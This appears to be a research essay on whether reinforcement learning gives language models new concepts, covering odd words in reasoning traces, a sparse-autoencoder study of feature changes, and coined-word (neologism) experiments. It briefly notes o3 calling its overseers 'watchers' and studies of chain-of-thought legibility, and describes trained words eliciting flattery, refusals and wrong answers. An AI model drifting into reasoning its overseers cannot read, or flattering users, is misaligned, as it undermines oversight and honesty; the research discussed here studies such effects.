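An odd word might have acquired a new meaning that helps the model solve problems. If so, according to 1a3orn, removing such words should hurt performance a great deal, and their frequencies should follow the same statistical law as words in human languages.

The word might also be a harmless habit. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins while wearing red socks and then wears them to every important game. Rewarding whole responses could easily produce such habits, because if a model happens to repeat a word after good reasoning and then gets the answer right, training makes both more likely. If the repetition is only a habit, removing it should make little or no difference to the model's accuracy.

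Alternatively, the wording might drift because nothing constrains it. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, favours this explanation for o3, which wrote phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that such wording is more efficient than English, since an efficient language would hardly need to repeat a word several times in a row.

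*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* provides some evidence that odd wording in a model's reasoning can be noise. The researchers trained small models on mathematics under various conditions. In several set-ups, especially those that made the choice of tokens more random, the models produced nonsensical tokens but still reached high accuracy.

A word can also be useful without meaning anything. 1a3orn suggests that filler may help a model break out of a repetitive line of reasoning. If so, removing the filler should somewhat worsen the model's performance, but replacing it with other filler should not.

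Removing words is an imperfect test because text with gaps is unlike anything the model wrote in training, just as a Pong screen without an opponent was unfamiliar to the Atari agents. Researchers could instead replace each odd word with a plain paraphrase in some responses and with an unrelated odd word in others, then let the model continue. If the word has a meaning that people can express, only the unrelated word should make the model's answers worse. If the word is only habit or noise, neither replacement should matter much. If both replacements make the answers equally worse, the word might have a meaning that the paraphrase missed, or the model might just depend on familiar text.

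In the examples so far, the words that people cannot translate also lack a stable meaning. o3 used "watchers" fairly consistently, usually for the people overseeing the model, which is close to the word's ordinary meaning. "Illusions" is much harder to translate, but its meaning shifted. A word for a new concept would need a meaning that is both consistent and unfamiliar.

### New features or old ones reweighted

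The words a model writes are only indirect evidence of what it represents. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at 13 points during reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on all the recordings, which gave them one fixed set of 12,288 directions, or features, that they could follow throughout training. Separate autoencoders would have produced a different set for each point.

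For each feature $f$, they compared its average strength at the start and at the end:

$$\Delta_f=\bar a_f(\text{end})-\bar a_f(\text{start})$$

About ten features accounted for most of the change. The features that became stronger responded mainly to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. Features for connecting text and for the things and units mentioned in a problem became weaker.

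The researchers then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activity, without any further training:

| Model | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format | Answer has the required tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

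This training mostly made the model present its answers in the format that earned the reward. Adding the features reproduced nearly all of the training's effect, but adding random directions did not.

Longer training had a larger effect, raising the share of right answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps. But Du and colleagues examined 29 problems that a related Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the original model could solve all of them when given 64 attempts at each. Training had made the model more likely to solve these problems, which it could already sometimes solve.

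They also found a group of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing these features from the trained model cut its accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, but strengthening them in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 percentage points gained through training. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have changed how the model keeps a calculation going, not just how active a few features are.

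### Could a fixed set reveal a new feature?

In principle, the autoencoder could have given a feature that appeared halfway through training its own direction, because it learned from the later stages of training as well as the original model. The feature would have been inactive at the start and active later. An autoencoder trained only on the original model would have had to represent everything new in terms of old features.

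The study could easily have missed a new feature. The features it found left 52% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained at the start of training and 54% at the end, so a new feature could be in the unexplained half. Korznikov and colleagues also showed with artificial data that autoencoders are particularly bad at finding rare features. And Du and colleagues measured the main changes at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. This kept the text identical at every stage, which makes the comparison fair, but it would miss a feature that becomes active only in the middle of a long solution.

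Du and colleagues describe an artificial benchmark with known features for testing whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but they report no results from it. Until someone shows that the method detects a new feature when there is one, its failure to find any is weak evidence that there are none.

Qwen was the only model in Sullivan and Koller's experiment whose wording did not drift, apparently because it could already solve most of the problems. Llama had to learn more, so it would be a better model to search for new features.

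Reweighting can also matter more than it sounds, as it did in Samuel's checkers program. A model could acquire a new concept by combining old features in a new way, and a list of changes in single features would not reveal it.

### The case for coining words

If a model has a concept that people lack, people need a way to talk about it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin new words for machines' concepts and for human concepts that machines misunderstand. Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study, and both papers assume that machines know things that people do not.

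Its argument is mainly practical. A complete account of a network's arithmetic is too detailed to be useful, and a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague. People keep using words that are general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. Words also combine, so someone who has learned a new one can put "very" or "not" in front of it.

A new word also helps avoid a mistake that worried McDermott. Researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a review was positive, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer to call what the unit tracks "sentiment$_M$", with $M$ for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has discovered. Like Rorty, they think the old vocabulary can hold back inquiry.

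Their method relies on the way language models read text. A model first turns every token into an embedding, a list of numbers it learned in training. The researchers add a made-up word $w$ with its own embedding $E_w$ and put it into instructions such as "Give me a $w$ answer". Each instruction $x$ comes with a response $y_c$ that fits the intended concept and another, $y_r$, that does not. Training then adjusts only the new embedding:

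$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y_c,y_r)\big]$$

The loss $L$ falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one. The model's own weights stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. The word can therefore only elicit abilities the model already has.

One of their new words stood for variety. When they repeatedly asked a model called Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of having named a number chosen at random from that range, while random guessing would have had a 69% chance after ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

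Only one of the researchers' words was meant to convey a concept from the machine to people. They had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word, "good$_M$", on the ones it scored highest and lowest. Asking for "extremely good$_M$" responses gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5, and asking for "extremely not good$_M$" ones gave 3.2. The "extremely good$_M$" responses tended to be effusive, and the others included refusals. The differences are small, and the researchers could describe them in ordinary English.

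### Models that describe the new words

A person can't tell what a new word means from its embedding, which is a list of numbers, but can ask the model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, on a later version of Gemma. They then asked the model for synonyms and for answers to longer questions, and used a stronger model to turn the replies into a description.

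A model may of course make up a description that has nothing to do with the word. To check, the researchers replaced the new word in the instruction with the synonym or description and measured how much of the effect remained:

$$\text{share of effect}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{score without any instruction}}{\text{score of the training examples}-\text{score without any instruction}}$$

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
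|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. In an early experiment, Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on one-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a failure but tested the word anyway. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the one-sentence length of the training examples. The word also shortened the typical response of a different model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

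In his summary, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt says that "lack" captured the clipped tone of the new word better than asking Gemma for a single sentence did. The concept behind this strange label is an ordinary one, since "clipped" describes the resulting style well. Part of the effect may come from the odd request itself. "Text" achieved 60% of the effect for one-sentence answers, although "record" had no effect. Trying a few dozen random nouns would show how unusual "lack" is.

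Two expressions can also have the same effect without having the same meaning. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words, strings of characters or misspellings. It produced answers that scored higher for wrongness than the training examples, but nobody would accept it as a definition of "incorrect".

### Whether a paraphrase would do

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider the objection that people already have all the words they need, because they can describe a new concept in a longer phrase. They accept that this may always be possible but argue that it would be hopelessly clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form words like "houseboat".

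The follow-up gives the objection some support. On average, the long descriptions achieved 83% of the effect and the new words 92%, but the whole difference comes from one concept, frequent use of the word "like". Without that concept, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. The model's description of it failed, but the concept is easy to put into English as "use the word 'like' a lot".

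This was almost inevitable because the researchers chose concepts they could already describe and used those descriptions to produce the training examples. The experiments show that a new embedding can convey a concept to a model, but they don't show that any concept requires a new embedding.

A harder test asked Gemma for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than the standard response. People can define this concept but can't easily recognise examples of it. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with a new word for the concept and 28% with five examples in the instruction. For short answers, the examples worked better, at 92% against 74%. So a new word can help with a concept that is hard to pick up from a few examples. But the comparison did not include a written description, and it tested whether the word helped the model rather than a person.

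People would still have to learn what a coined word means from a paraphrase or examples. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had only unnamed examples. A new embedding is also specific to one model, and if separate training runs diverge, that model's successor may need a different one.

Naming something too early is also risky, because a name suggests a single concept, and nobody yet knows whether AlphaZero's moves to g5 and d2 belong together. But a coined word could also be most useful here, since no one can write a paraphrase. Players could use a provisional name to collect more examples and argue about which ones belong, and drop it if they could not agree.
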